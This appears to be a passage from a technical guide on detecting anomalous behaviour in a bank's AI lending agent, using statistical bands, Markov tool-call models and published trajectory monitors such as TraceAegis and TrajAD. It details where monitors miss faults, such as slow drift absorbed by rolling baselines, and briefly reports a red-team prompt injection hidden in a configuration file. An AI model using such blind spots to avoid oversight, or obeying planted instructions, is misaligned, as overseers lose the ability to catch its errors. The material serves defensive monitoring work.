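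Both kinds of band apply to a series of values over time, usually a total or an average over many sessions. They detect different things than a test on single sessions does. An average hour has about 417 lending sessions, so the hourly average of tool calls per session has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{417}$, or 0.098, if the sessions are independent.

- One session loops and makes 60 calls. Its own z-score is 26, but it raises the hourly average by only 0.125, or 1.3 standard errors, which is well inside the band.
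- After a change of instructions, every session makes half a call more. Each session moves by a quarter of a standard deviation, which no test on single sessions would notice. The hourly average moves by 5 standard errors.

The bank needs both. It can also apply a band to the hourly maximum instead of the average, which would expose the loop. CloudWatch fits a separate model for each statistic of each measure, so the maximum needs its own model.

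Averages are also closer to a normal distribution than values from single sessions, even for token counts, so sigma rules suit them better. Averaging also leaves fewer values to test. Twenty series checked once an hour make 480 tests a day, which would produce about 22 false alarms at 2 sigma and about one at 3 sigma.

### AWS's recommended thresholds

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* repeats the advice to collect two to four weeks of data first, because detectors with too little history produce false alarms and people stop trusting them. It is unusually specific about numbers, giving sigma levels for the CloudWatch bands and fixed multiples for faults typical of agents.

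| Signal | AWS's threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure with a baseline | Warning at 2 sigma, critical at 3 sigma | 12 and 14 tool calls in a lending session |
| Tokens, as a sign of a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average | 225,000 tokens in a lending session |
| Tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate | 24 calls in a lending session |
| Stored memory | Doubling within an hour | Growth from 2 to 4 gigabytes |
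| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average | A case that costs 20 cents instead of 10 |

AWS presents the multiples as initial values and reports no experiments behind them. They are weak thresholds because they ignore how widely each measure varies. For the lending agent's tool calls, three times the average is 8 sigma, so the rule would miss the session with 15 calls and most milder faults. Token counts have a long tail, so about 80 harmless sessions a day would exceed five times the average. If case costs are as skewed as tokens, about 10% of harmless cases cost more than twice the average, so that rule makes sense only for averages over many cases.

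The 2-sigma warning is also far too loose for single sessions. It would flag 4.6% of them on one measure and about 60% on at least one of 20 independent measures. AWS intends it for the CloudWatch bands, where it is workable as long as warnings don't wake anyone up.

The advice also doesn't quite fit CloudWatch, which trains on two weeks of data at most. A third and fourth week don't improve its model, but they let the bank check whether the thresholds work on data the model wasn't trained on.

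### Combinations of measures

Two measures can each have an ordinary value while their combination is unusual. In the lending agent, suppose tool calls and the logarithm of tokens have a correlation of 0.9. A session with 12 calls and 163,000 tokens is 2 sigma above the mean on both measures, which is consistent with a joint application with long documents. A session with 12 calls and 6,700 tokens is 2 sigma above the mean for calls but 2 sigma below it for log tokens, perhaps because the tools are returning empty results and the agent keeps trying. A 3-sigma rule applied to each measure separately flags neither session.

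The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a session with measures $x$, baseline averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of how the measures vary together), its square is

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

For two measures with z-scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

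For the joint application, $D^2 = (4 - 7.2 + 4)/0.19$, or about 4.2. For the session with the empty results, $D^2 = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80$. If both measures are normally distributed, a threshold of 11.8 flags the same 0.27% of harmless sessions as the 3-sigma rule, so only the second session is an anomaly. Using a single distance instead of many separate tests also avoids most of the extra false alarms that come from running many tests.

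$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. Twenty measures have 20 variances and 190 correlations, and errors in these matter most when two measures are nearly duplicates, because the formula then magnifies tiny differences between them. A common shortcut is to keep only the directions in which the data vary most (the principal components). *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026) keeps 95% of the variance in this way. This would be a mistake for the lending agent. Its calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.9, so the direction in which they rise together accounts for exactly 95% of the variance. The shortcut would discard the other direction and give the session with the empty results a distance of 0.

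Results for agents are mixed. Dubey compared a Mahalanobis-based monitor with a small recurrent network (a model that carries information from one step to the next) on real agent runs. He measured both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. The Mahalanobis monitor did better on two collections of short runs, scoring 0.848 against the network's 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other. On ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe runs built by other researchers, the Mahalanobis monitor scored 0.457, no better than guessing, while the network scored 0.779.

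An isolation forest makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of baseline sessions, often 256.
2. Pick a measure at random and a random cut between its lowest and highest value in the sample. Divide the sessions at the cut.
3. Repeat within each part until every session is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
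4. Build many such trees, often 100.
5. Pass the session to be tested through every tree and count the cuts needed to isolate it.

Unusual sessions need fewer cuts. If 255 sessions have between 4 and 12 tool calls and one has 16, a first cut on tool calls isolates the odd one whenever it falls between 12 and 16, which happens a third of the time. A session with 8 calls usually needs many cuts. The score is

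$$s = 2^{-\bar{h}/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\left(\ln(n-1) + 0.5772\right) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average number of cuts and $c(n)$ is roughly the number to expect for a sample of $n$ sessions. For $n = 256$, $c(n)$ is 10.24. A session that takes 4 cuts on average scores $2^{-4/10.24} = 0.76$, and one that takes 10.24 scores 0.5. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly.

The score has no natural threshold, so users commonly choose what share of the training data to flag. Chen and colleagues chose 1%. At the bank, that setting would flag about 100 sessions on a day when nothing was wrong.

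The same paper is one of the few to compare all three methods, though on servers that run AI models rather than on agents. Chen and colleagues injected faults, such as a cap on the processors' power, and divided the hardware measurements into three-second windows. They checked whether the flagged windows matched the fault's known pattern.

| Method | Flagged windows that matched the fault | Matching windows that it flagged | Flagged windows on healthy runs that resembled a known fault |
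|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 6.2% | 81.3% | 3.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 23.4% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2.3% |
| At least two of the three | 40.0% | 51.2% | 0% |

The vote gave the best balance, and combining methods that fail in different ways seems sensible for agents too. The percentages deserve less weight because the researchers had no independent record of which windows were faulty and used z-scores to build the patterns.

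Counts can't reveal a fault that leaves them unchanged, however they are combined. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers to recognise sessions in which an attacker had altered tool inputs or outputs. AUROC was 0.64 when the classifiers used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, and rose to at least 0.89 when they used the text of the arguments and responses. Some of that gain may be spurious, because the attacked sessions in the main dataset all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the classifiers may have partly recognised the model's writing rather than the attack. Still, the classifiers scored only 0.64 without the text even though they had been trained on labelled attacks, which a baseline doesn't have.

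A direct check may do better than any of these statistics when someone can specify what a correct session must contain. On one set of runs, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. A program that recomputed the agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged no healthy runs.

### New agents and changed models

A new agent has no history, so missing data can trigger its alarms. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch now supports warm-up periods for alarms* (2026) describes an option to prevent this by delaying an alarm for a set time after its creation. However, the alarm doesn't monitor the agent during the delay, when mistakes in the agent's design are most likely to appear.

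Test runs before release can supply a first baseline. Dubey's monitors need about 15 healthy runs to start, but a standard deviation estimated from 15 values is typically off by about 19%. A limit intended to be 3 sigma may therefore be 2.4 or 3.6. At 10,000 sessions a day, the lower limit would raise roughly 150 false alarms and the higher one roughly 3. The bank could use fixed limits at first, such as no more than two credit reports per applicant, since these come from the agent's task and need no history.

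Another option is to borrow the baseline of similar agents, but the similarity has to be close. Dubey fitted a monitor to an agent running on one model and applied it to an agent with the same task and tools running on a different model. It flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, about the same as guessing. After he refitted it on the new agent's own healthy runs, AUROC rose to 0.885.

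Token counts alone can differ enough between models to cause this. In *GABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of graphs (networks of linked items), Gemini-3-Flash read an average of 492,259 input tokens in one group of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 56,786, with the same tools and surrounding software. If the bank switched from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Gemini-3-Flash, every session could look like an anomaly. If it switched the other way, a ninefold increase in tokens could go unnoticed. A change of model should therefore start a new baseline. So should a change in the sampling randomness or the set of tools, which Dubey also found to be part of what a baseline describes.

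Peers can also share a fault. Chen and colleagues point out that companies set up machines in batches, so a configuration mistake can affect the whole batch from the first day and leave no healthy machine to compare with. If the bank copies the lending agent's instructions to a mortgage agent, both may pull credit reports before reading the consent, and comparing the two agents won't reveal the mistake.

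### Baselines that absorb bad behaviour

An agent's normal behaviour changes over time, so a baseline frozen at release will eventually trigger alerts every day. AWS recommends a rolling baseline, recalculated weekly for agents still under development and monthly or less often for stable ones. However, a rolling baseline also incorporates misbehaviour. CloudWatch includes spikes from the previous 14 days in its predictions, so an incident that nobody excludes from the training data can widen the band of expected values and make the next incident harder to detect.

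Gradual change is a worse problem for a rolling baseline. Suppose the lending agent makes 0.1 more tool calls per session each day, and the bank compares each day's average with the average of the previous 14 days, plus or minus two standard deviations of those daily averages. Each day's average is 0.75 above the 14-day average, but the steady rise also spreads out the 14 daily averages, giving them a standard deviation of 0.42. The z-score is therefore 1.8 every day, and the average never leaves the band, even though after 60 days the agent makes 14 calls per session instead of 8. A steeper steady rise would also go undetected, because the difference and the standard deviation grow in proportion. In practice random variation would occasionally trigger an alarm, but not because of the trend.

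CloudWatch's model is more elaborate, but it also follows slow, long-term trends, which AWS presents as a convenience because nobody has to adjust the threshold by hand. This is reasonable for disk space, but it hides the problem when an agent gradually pulls more credit reports than it needs. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration*, from the documentation for its China regions, describes a setting for how fast the model adapts and warns that faster adaptation makes it more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. A second setting removes outliers from the training data, which helps with sudden spikes but not with a slow rise, because no single day is an outlier.

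The bank can keep two baselines for this reason. The rolling one catches sudden departures. The other is computed from a fixed period that someone has examined and approved, and the bank compares the rolling baseline with it. In the example, the two differ by a full tool call within about three weeks. Someone then has to decide whether the change is legitimate. If it is, the bank approves a new fixed baseline and records who approved it, when, and which sessions it was computed from.

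## Detecting unusual sequences of tool calls

Counts can't reveal a session in which the agent makes the right calls in the wrong order. Suppose the lending agent is working on a couple's joint application and takes one applicant at a time. The normal order is:

`read → credit → score → read → credit → score → send`

One day the agent sends the decision too early:

`read → credit → score → read → send → credit → score`

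Both sessions have two reads, two credit reports, two scores and one decision. Their token counts are almost the same and neither has an error, so their z-scores, Mahalanobis distances and isolation forest scores are nearly equal. In the second session, though, the bank gave the couple its decision before checking the second applicant.

### A Markov model of the lending agent

A first-order Markov model predicts each call from the call just before it. The bank builds one by counting what the agent did after each tool in past sessions and turning the counts into shares. *EATS* (2026), a study of medical agents, and *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, both use tables of this kind to describe how agents move between tools. The lending agent's table might look like this:

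| Current call | Next: read | Next: credit | Next: score | Next: send | Session ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_application` | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0 |
| `pull_credit_report` | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0 |
| `score_applicant` | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0 |
| `send_decision` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The surprise of a step, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{next call} \mid \text{current call}).$$

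The usual step from `read_application` to `pull_credit_report` has a probability of 0.95, or 0.07 bits of surprisal. A jump from `read_application` to `send_decision` has a probability of 0.001, or about 10 bits.

A rare step can be legitimate. The agent reads about 23,400 applications a day, so it makes this jump about 23 times. Some of those sessions may be fine, for example if the bank refuses applicants under 18 without a credit check. A common step can also break a rule. If a third of sessions begin with the credit report, as in the earlier consent example, that opening scores only 1.6 bits. When the bank knows that one call must come before another, a written rule is a better check than a probability.

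The early decision also contains a step that never occurred in the baseline, from `send_decision` to `pull_credit_report`. Its estimated probability is zero, which makes its surprise infinite. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small constant $\alpha$ to every count:

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{n_{ab} + \alpha}{n_a + \alpha m},$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of times $b$ followed $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times anything followed $a$, and $m$ is the number of possible next steps (here 5, counting the end of the session). With $\alpha = 1$ and two weeks of data, the unseen step has a probability of 1 in 140,005 and carries 17 bits. With only 500 past sessions it would carry 9 bits, which makes sense because 500 sessions are weaker evidence that the step never happens. *TRACER* (2026), which uses transition frequencies to help agents choose tools, adds its constant to the probability instead, also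 to keep the logarithm finite.

Longer sessions collect more surprise even if nothing is wrong. The couple's normal session adds up to 2.4 bits, and the five business partners' session, with 16 calls, to 5.5. The bank can correct for this by dividing by the number of steps:

$$\bar{S} = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_{i-1}).$$

The two normal sessions then score about 0.4 bits per step, while the early decision scores 4.7. But an average hides single bad steps in long sessions. One 10-bit surprise among 200 calls adds only 0.05 bits to the average, so the bank should also record the highest single surprise.

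The model predicts each call from only the one before it. Sessions simulated from the table average 8 calls, as the real ones do, but their standard deviation is about 5 instead of 2. This is because the chance of another applicant after a score is 0.54 no matter how many the agent has already handled. A session with 20 applicants would contain no surprising step, so the bank still needs counts to detect it. A second-order model, which uses the last two calls, has up to 16 rows for four tools. For 50 tools, it has up to 2,500 rows, most of which would have little or no data.

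It also ignores arguments and results. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) extends surprise to the text a tool returns, using a language model's probabilities averaged over the text's tokens. It computes the surprise once from the tool's specification alone and once from everything in the session so far. A result can look normal on its own but surprising in context. This might help with the bank's namesake problem, since a report of an old default is ordinary, but its birth date is surprising if the application gave a different one.

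Transition tables also change for harmless reasons. In *EATS*, an agent received evidence about how reliable its tools were on each case. The share of steps from its question-answering tool that went to its classifier fell from 0.29 to 0.16, and the share that called the question-answering tool again rose from 0.05 to 0.18. A monitor using the old table would assign 4.3 bits of surprisal to each of those repeated calls. Logging faults can also look like anomalies. *IDE-Bench* leaves the rarest transitions out of its chart because they often come from rarely used tools or malformed records, but a Markov detector would flag those transitions.

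### TraceAegis: levels, units and conditions

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, combine the order of calls with their content. Their method needs only what a gateway can record, namely each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence. One of their test agents reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. The method works on it as follows:

1. Recover the levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has held in any past session. The algorithm then reduces the level numbers until they never fall along a past session and never rise by more than one at a time. Looking up symptom keywords comes first, recommending departments second, and fetching a department's checklist third. Some sessions visit orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so both departments end up on the same level.
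2. Extract execution units. A session that goes through both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. The order of the two visits no longer matters.
3. Write the conditions. A language model reads the arguments and results in each unit and writes a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges the rules of units with the same tools, giving "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
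4. Check the structure. The method splits a new session in the same way and flags it if any unit is missing from the past sessions.
5. Check the meaning. If the structure passes, a language model compares the session's conditions with the rule. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails here, even though the order of calls is familiar.

The last check is lenient. The published prompt accepts two sets of conditions if at least one pair of items is similar, and it lets an empty value match anything. At the bank, a refusal with an empty credit score might therefore pass.

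Loops are a bigger problem for the lending agent. Because levels never fall along a past session, every tool called between two calls to the same tool must share that tool's level. Joint applications therefore put reading, credit reports and scoring on one level, with `send_decision` below them. The method then splits an ordinary session into three units, one of which is `read → send`, so a session that reads an application and immediately sends a decision passes the structural check. This affects the clinic agent less because each department has its own tool. The bank could avoid the problem by splitting each session by applicant before the analysis.

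The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a carmaker. For each agent, they collected 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal behaviours. Half of the abnormal ones followed unseen, malicious sequences, and half followed familiar sequences with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing (the paper's introduction swaps these scores). In purchasing, it caught all 150 unseen sequences but missed 20 of the 150 with wrong content. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it missed 86 of those 150.

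The published precision, recall and accuracy imply about 10 false alarms among 300 benign clinic sessions (3%) and 21 among 300 purchasing sessions (7%). At those rates, the bank would have between 300 and 700 false alarms a day.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Liu, Ruan and colleagues removed them one at a time on the clinic agent.

| Version | F1 with GPT-OSS-120B | F1 with DeepSeek-V3 |
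|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Without the conditions | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Without the levels | 0.499 | 0.756 |
| Language model alone | 0.865 | 0.850 |

The levels matter most. Without them, the language model wrote rules for whole sessions. In one example, it mixed visits to three departments into a single rule and left out part of the oncology visit. A bank that skipped the levels would do better to ask the language model directly.

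The red-team test is closer to real use. In an authorised sandbox, a technology company's internal testers attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, or 94.3%. The paper gives no false alarm rate for this test, so the result is evidence only about recall.

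### Trajectory Guard: a network trained on good sessions

The structural check in TraceAegis gives a yes-or-no answer, so one harmless new ordering is enough to flag a session. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a neural network that gives a continuous score instead. A general-purpose text model turns the task and each step into embeddings (lists of numbers). One part of the network compresses the task into a list of 128 numbers, $v_t$. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and compresses them into another list of 128, $v_s$, from which a second recurrent network tries to reconstruct the steps. The two recurrent networks form an autoencoder, which usually reconstructs input less accurately when it is unlike the training data.

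The training loss has two parts:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_s') + 1\bigr) + 0.5\,L_{\text{rec}}.$$

Here $d$ is distance and $v_s'$ represents the steps from another task. The contrastive part, before the plus sign, is small when the steps are closer to their own task than to another task. The reconstruction error $L_{\text{rec}}$ is small when the steps form a familiar sequence. On a validation set, the contrastive part alone reached an F1 score of 0.82, the reconstruction part alone reached 0.75, and the two together reached 0.92.

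The contrastive part may add less for the bank's lending agent, because all its tasks are loan applications and the steps for one applicant suit nearly every other. Advani's data cover many kinds of task, so the steps for one are usually wrong for another.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good sequences. GPT-5 made anomalies for testing by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into other good sequences, such as closing the music app halfway through a search for new releases. Some of these anomalies also went into the validation set used to choose the alarm threshold, so the method needs examples of bad sessions as well as good ones.

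| Detector | F1 on artificial anomalies | Time per session |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.55 | Not given |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | Not given |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms (161 ms without a graphics processor) |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |

The three standard detectors at the top failed because Advani gave them the average of all the step embeddings in a session. An average loses the order of the steps, and one bad step barely changes it. The isolation forest scored 0.53, but flagging every sequence would have scored about 0.63, because about 46% of the test sequences were anomalous. This result applies to averaged text embeddings, and an isolation forest may still be useful on well-chosen counts.

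Trajectory Guard was 17 times as fast as the fastest judge in the comparison, though the best judge was slightly more accurate. The speed matters if the monitor has to run before each `send_decision` call. At half a second per session, the fastest judge could check the bank's 10,000 sessions one after another in about an hour and a half, which is fast enough for a review at the end of the day.

The F1 score fell from 0.96 for sequences of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for those with 11 or more. Advani attributes this to representing every session, however long, with 128 numbers. The network caught 86% and 92% of the sequences in two outside collections of attacks and failures. Neither collection included normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In the test with artificial anomalies, the network's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal sequences.

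### TrajAD: finding the first bad step

An engineer who receives a flagged session still has to find the fault in it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a language model to give both a verdict and the number of the first bad step. They needed many sessions with a known fault, and made them by a method they call "perturb and complete":

1. Take a good session and choose a step, preferably in the middle.
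2. Change that step, for example by inserting flawed reasoning or a wrong argument.
3. Have a strong language model continue the session from there, consistently with the fault.
4. Label the changed step as the first error.

This produced 31,742 faulty sessions, each paired with the good session it came from. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

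There are three types of fault. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or makes an incorrect call. In an inefficient process, it reaches the right result but takes unnecessary steps, such as pulling the same credit report twice. In an unwarranted continuation, it keeps working when it should stop, for instance after an applicant has withdrawn. A Markov model would often miss this last type, because each step can be ordinary and only the text of the withdrawal shows that the agent should have stopped.

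TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, further trained on these pairs. The training raised the model's macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous sessions) from 70.4% to 81.8%, and its score for locating the fault from 5.5% to 53.8%. A fault counted as located only if the model named the right step and described the error in words that roughly matched the label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

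The paper concludes that general-purpose models of any size can't locate errors, but the largest model in its main comparison has only 8 billion parameters. In Zhu and Pu's tests, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the step where a planted fault began in 97.2% of faulty traces. The faults were different, so the two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable, but Zhu and Pu's result makes the general conclusion hard to accept. The narrower finding, that training on labelled faults greatly improves a small model, seems sound. Some of the skill also transfers to unfamiliar tasks. A version trained without tasks in simulated physical environments still reached 83.1% macro-F1 on them, though it located only 38.3% of the faults, compared with 52.5% when its training included such tasks.

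*ProjGuard* (2026) independently tests TrajAD on agents that operate a computer. With TrajAD monitoring the agents, 20% of runs were unsafe and 54% completed their task, compared with 16% and 58% with another monitor, ShieldAgent. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated trials. Latency was 85 seconds with TrajAD and 80 seconds with ShieldAgent, which would be inconvenient for an applicant waiting online.

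TrajAD proposes that an agent return to the state before the fault and try again. This works for a calculation, but the bank cannot take back a letter it has sent. TrajAD checks sessions at fixed intervals, so the bank would need an additional check immediately before `send_decision`.

A detector can learn to locate bad steps from successful runs, without labelled faults. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on just 100 successful runs to predict how the language model's internal state should develop during a run. The network's predictions are used to score each step by the squared distance between prediction and reality, and other successful runs are used to set the alarm threshold. The method was 200 to 5,000 times faster than asking language models to find the faulty steps, and its F1 scores were higher. However,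 it starts from runs already known to have failed, and it needs the model's internal states, which companies that use a model through an online service usually can't obtain.

### Graphs of several agents

When agents pass work to each other, the order of calls within one agent is only part of the record. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents a system of agents as a graph and looks for anomalies in nodes, edges and whole paths. In the bank's case, a node might be the document-checking agent and an edge its reply to the lending agent. A direct edge from the checking agent to `send_decision` would be unusual. A path can also be wrong even if every hand-off in it is familiar, for example if the case returns to the lending agent for a decision without passing through scoring. This analysis requires traces that are joined across hand-offs, because otherwise the graph will have missing connections.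 *SentinelAgent* also uses a language model that reviews the graph against security policies and can intervene. Advani describes the evaluation of *SentinelAgent* as qualitative.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares the agents with one another instead of with past sessions. It averages the representations of all the agents' messages to get the conversation's theme, then scores each agent by its distance from that average. The method adapts to new topics, but it needs enough honest agents to set the theme. With only two agents, both are equally far from the average, so the bank couldn't use it to tell whether the lending agent or the checking agent was at fault.

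Independent tests give little evidence that the graph itself helps. Zavrak represented each session as a graph of tool calls, linked by their order and by the data passed between them. Three kinds of graph network reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.92 at recognising attacks. A plain network without the links reached 0.90, and decision trees using only the pooled text reached about 0.97.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested detectors on 660 runs of airline and retail service agents. Their version of a detector that looks for repeated cycles had an AUROC of 0.67, and their version of one that looks for rare graph structures had 0.62. Counting the steps gave 0.72. In most of the failures the agent gave up early, which doesn't necessarily create a loop or an unusual link. The comparison therefore puts these methods at a disadvantage,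 and the original systems might do somewhat better. Still, a detector isn't worth running if it can't beat a step count on the bank's own data.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data it needs | Anomalies it can detect | Cost of checking a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | Tool names from past sessions | Rare steps from one tool to the next | A table lookup per call |
| TraceAegis | Normal sessions with arguments and results | Unseen units, and familiar units with the wrong content | Language-model calls for the content check |
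| Trajectory Guard | Thousands of good sessions with their tasks, and some bad ones to set the threshold | Steps that don't suit the task or each other, mainly in short sessions | 32 ms on a graphics processor |
| TrajAD | Tens of thousands of labelled sessions | Errors, waste and failure to stop, with the first bad step | One or more passes through a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Graphs of agents | Traces joined across agents | Unusual hand-offs and paths | Low for the graph, higher with a language-model reviewer |

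The lending agent has four tools and calls them in a fairly fixed order, so the Markov model is a sensible start. It can also run before each call, so the bank can hold back a decision that directly follows `read_application`. The conditions in TraceAegis would add checks the Markov model lacks, such as whether a refusal fits the score. Trajectory Guard and TrajAD better suit a company with many agents and varied tasks, which has enough data to train them and too many sequences to describe by hand.

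### Artificial anomalies and unrealistic test sets

The published scores probably overstate how well these methods would work at the bank. Real faults are rare and take time to label, so researchers create synthetic ones, and a detector can learn to recognize artifacts of how they were made. Advani acknowledges that using GPT-5 to create the anomalies risks circularity. Zavrak cites other researchers' detector, which was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data.

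Length is one such mark, because inserting steps makes a sequence longer. Some of Trajectory Guard's success may come from detecting that extra length. In the TraceAegis clinic data, benign sessions average 4.7 calls, unseen malicious sequences 3.4, and familiar sequences with wrong content 6.6. Liu, Ruan and colleagues compare their method only with language models, and it would be useful to know how well a step count detects anomalies in the same sessions.

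The faulty step can also be guessed from its position. Naagarajan and Streif found that, in three of their groups of failed runs, always guessing the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label went on the step where they did so. The researchers replayed 596 failed runs to find the step after which success became impossible, but only 11.1% had such a step. For the rest, there may be no good answer to which step caused the failure.

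Training and test sessions can also be too alike. When Zavrak split sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both sets, a classifier using tool names and other metadata reached an AUROC of 0.90. When the two sets contained different tasks, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The classifier had partly learned which tools belonged to which task. If the bank deploys a detector on a single task, the detector can legitimately use some of this information, but the higher figure doesn't show how well it would work on a new product.

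Half the sessions in the TraceAegis and TrajAD tests were anomalous, and so were 83% in the full Trajectory Guard test. Bad sessions are much rarer in real traffic. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) analysed 347 traces that one working agent produced in eight days, and 92.5% of them were successful. Precision falls quickly as bad sessions become rarer. At a 10% false-positive rate, Naagarajan and Streif's best detector had a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

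Labelled failures from a company's own systems would be a better test, but collecting them takes a lot of work. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) presents 4,275 labelled examples from one multi-agent system and 894 from another. According to Zavrak, classifiers trained on such data detected up to 98% of failures. The bank could start by labelling a random sample of its ordinary sessions, which would at least give it a realistic false alarm rate.

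### Agents with no usual order

All of these methods work best when an agent usually calls its tools in a similar order. A coding or research agent may have no usual order. It may also use one tool for almost everything. A tool that runs terminal commands can list files, install software or delete a database, and all of these actions appear under the same tool name in the trace.

The monitor can classify steps more finely before it models their order. *Your Agent Has a Genome* uses about 300 lines of code to assign each call a type based on the tool, the form of its arguments and the agent's recent changes to data. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, groups steps by the similarity of their text, then treats a session as a series of moves between groups. He warns that groups made from old sessions may no longer fit when the agent's behaviour changes.

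Dividing steps into finer types doesn't make an agent's sequence predictable if its steps follow no regular order. The lending agent's steps average about 0.6 bits of surprise, calculated from its transition table. A research agent that was roughly equally likely to take any of ten types of step next, whatever it had just done, would average about 3.3 bits per step. A 10-bit jump stands out clearly against 0.6 bits but much less against 3.3.

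For such agents, looking for specific faults may be more productive than looking for unusual behavior in general. Taxi lets engineers search the full text of every step, and once they understand a fault, they can save the search as a check that fails whenever the pattern reappears. For example, if a research agent once copied a password into a report, a text search can catch the next copy anywhere in the session.

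## Detecting slow change without constant false alarms

A saved search finds a fault that someone has already seen. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour, its inputs or the model that grades it. It is harder to catch because each session can still look ordinary. For example, if the lending agent starts making one unneeded call in every tenth session, its average rises from 8 calls per session to 8.1.

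A test on hourly averages can detect such a change, but the bank has to run it repeatedly for months, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Methods for detecting drift differ mainly in how they limit that risk.

### Inputs, agent or grader

The bank can't have people read 10,000 sessions a day. It might instead have a second language model, the grader or "judge", score each refusal letter between 0 and 1. Suppose the average score slips from 0.82 to 0.78 over a month. There are at least three possible explanations:

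- The inputs changed. A new partner website sends more self-employed applicants, whose refusals are harder to explain.
- The agent changed. An engineer edited its instructions, or the vendor put a new model behind the same name.
- The grader changed. Its vendor updated it, and it now marks the same letters more strictly.

Xie (2026) adds a system's retrieved documents, tools, user feedback and refusal policy in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. Mistakes in both directions are harmful. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a team can roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real fault as a quirk of the grader.

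The bank can tell which of the three has changed by holding some of them fixed. It keeps 200 old letters and has the current grader score them again. Neither the applicants nor the agent can affect those letters, so if their scores change, the grader has changed. The bank also runs a set of old applications through the current agent, with simulated tools so that no letters go out. If the old letters keep their scores but the agent's new letters for the old applications score lower, the agent has changed. If both sets of scores hold steady while live scores fall, the most likely cause is a change in the inputs, though this test can't detect a change in the real tools.

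### The population stability index

AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends taking the baseline from early production data, because a system's performance there may differ from its release targets. For shares, such as the mix of tools an agent uses, a common way to compare live data with a baseline is the population stability index (PSI):

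$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the baseline share of category $i$ and $a_i$ is its current share.

An application with one applicant takes four calls if the agent repeats nothing, so each of the four tools has 25% of the calls. If the agent starts pulling every credit report twice, there are five calls, and the mix becomes 40% for `pull_credit_report` and 20% for each of the others:

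$$\text{PSI} = 0.15 \ln 1.6 + 3 \times (-0.05)\ln 0.8 = 0.070 + 0.033 \approx 0.10.$$

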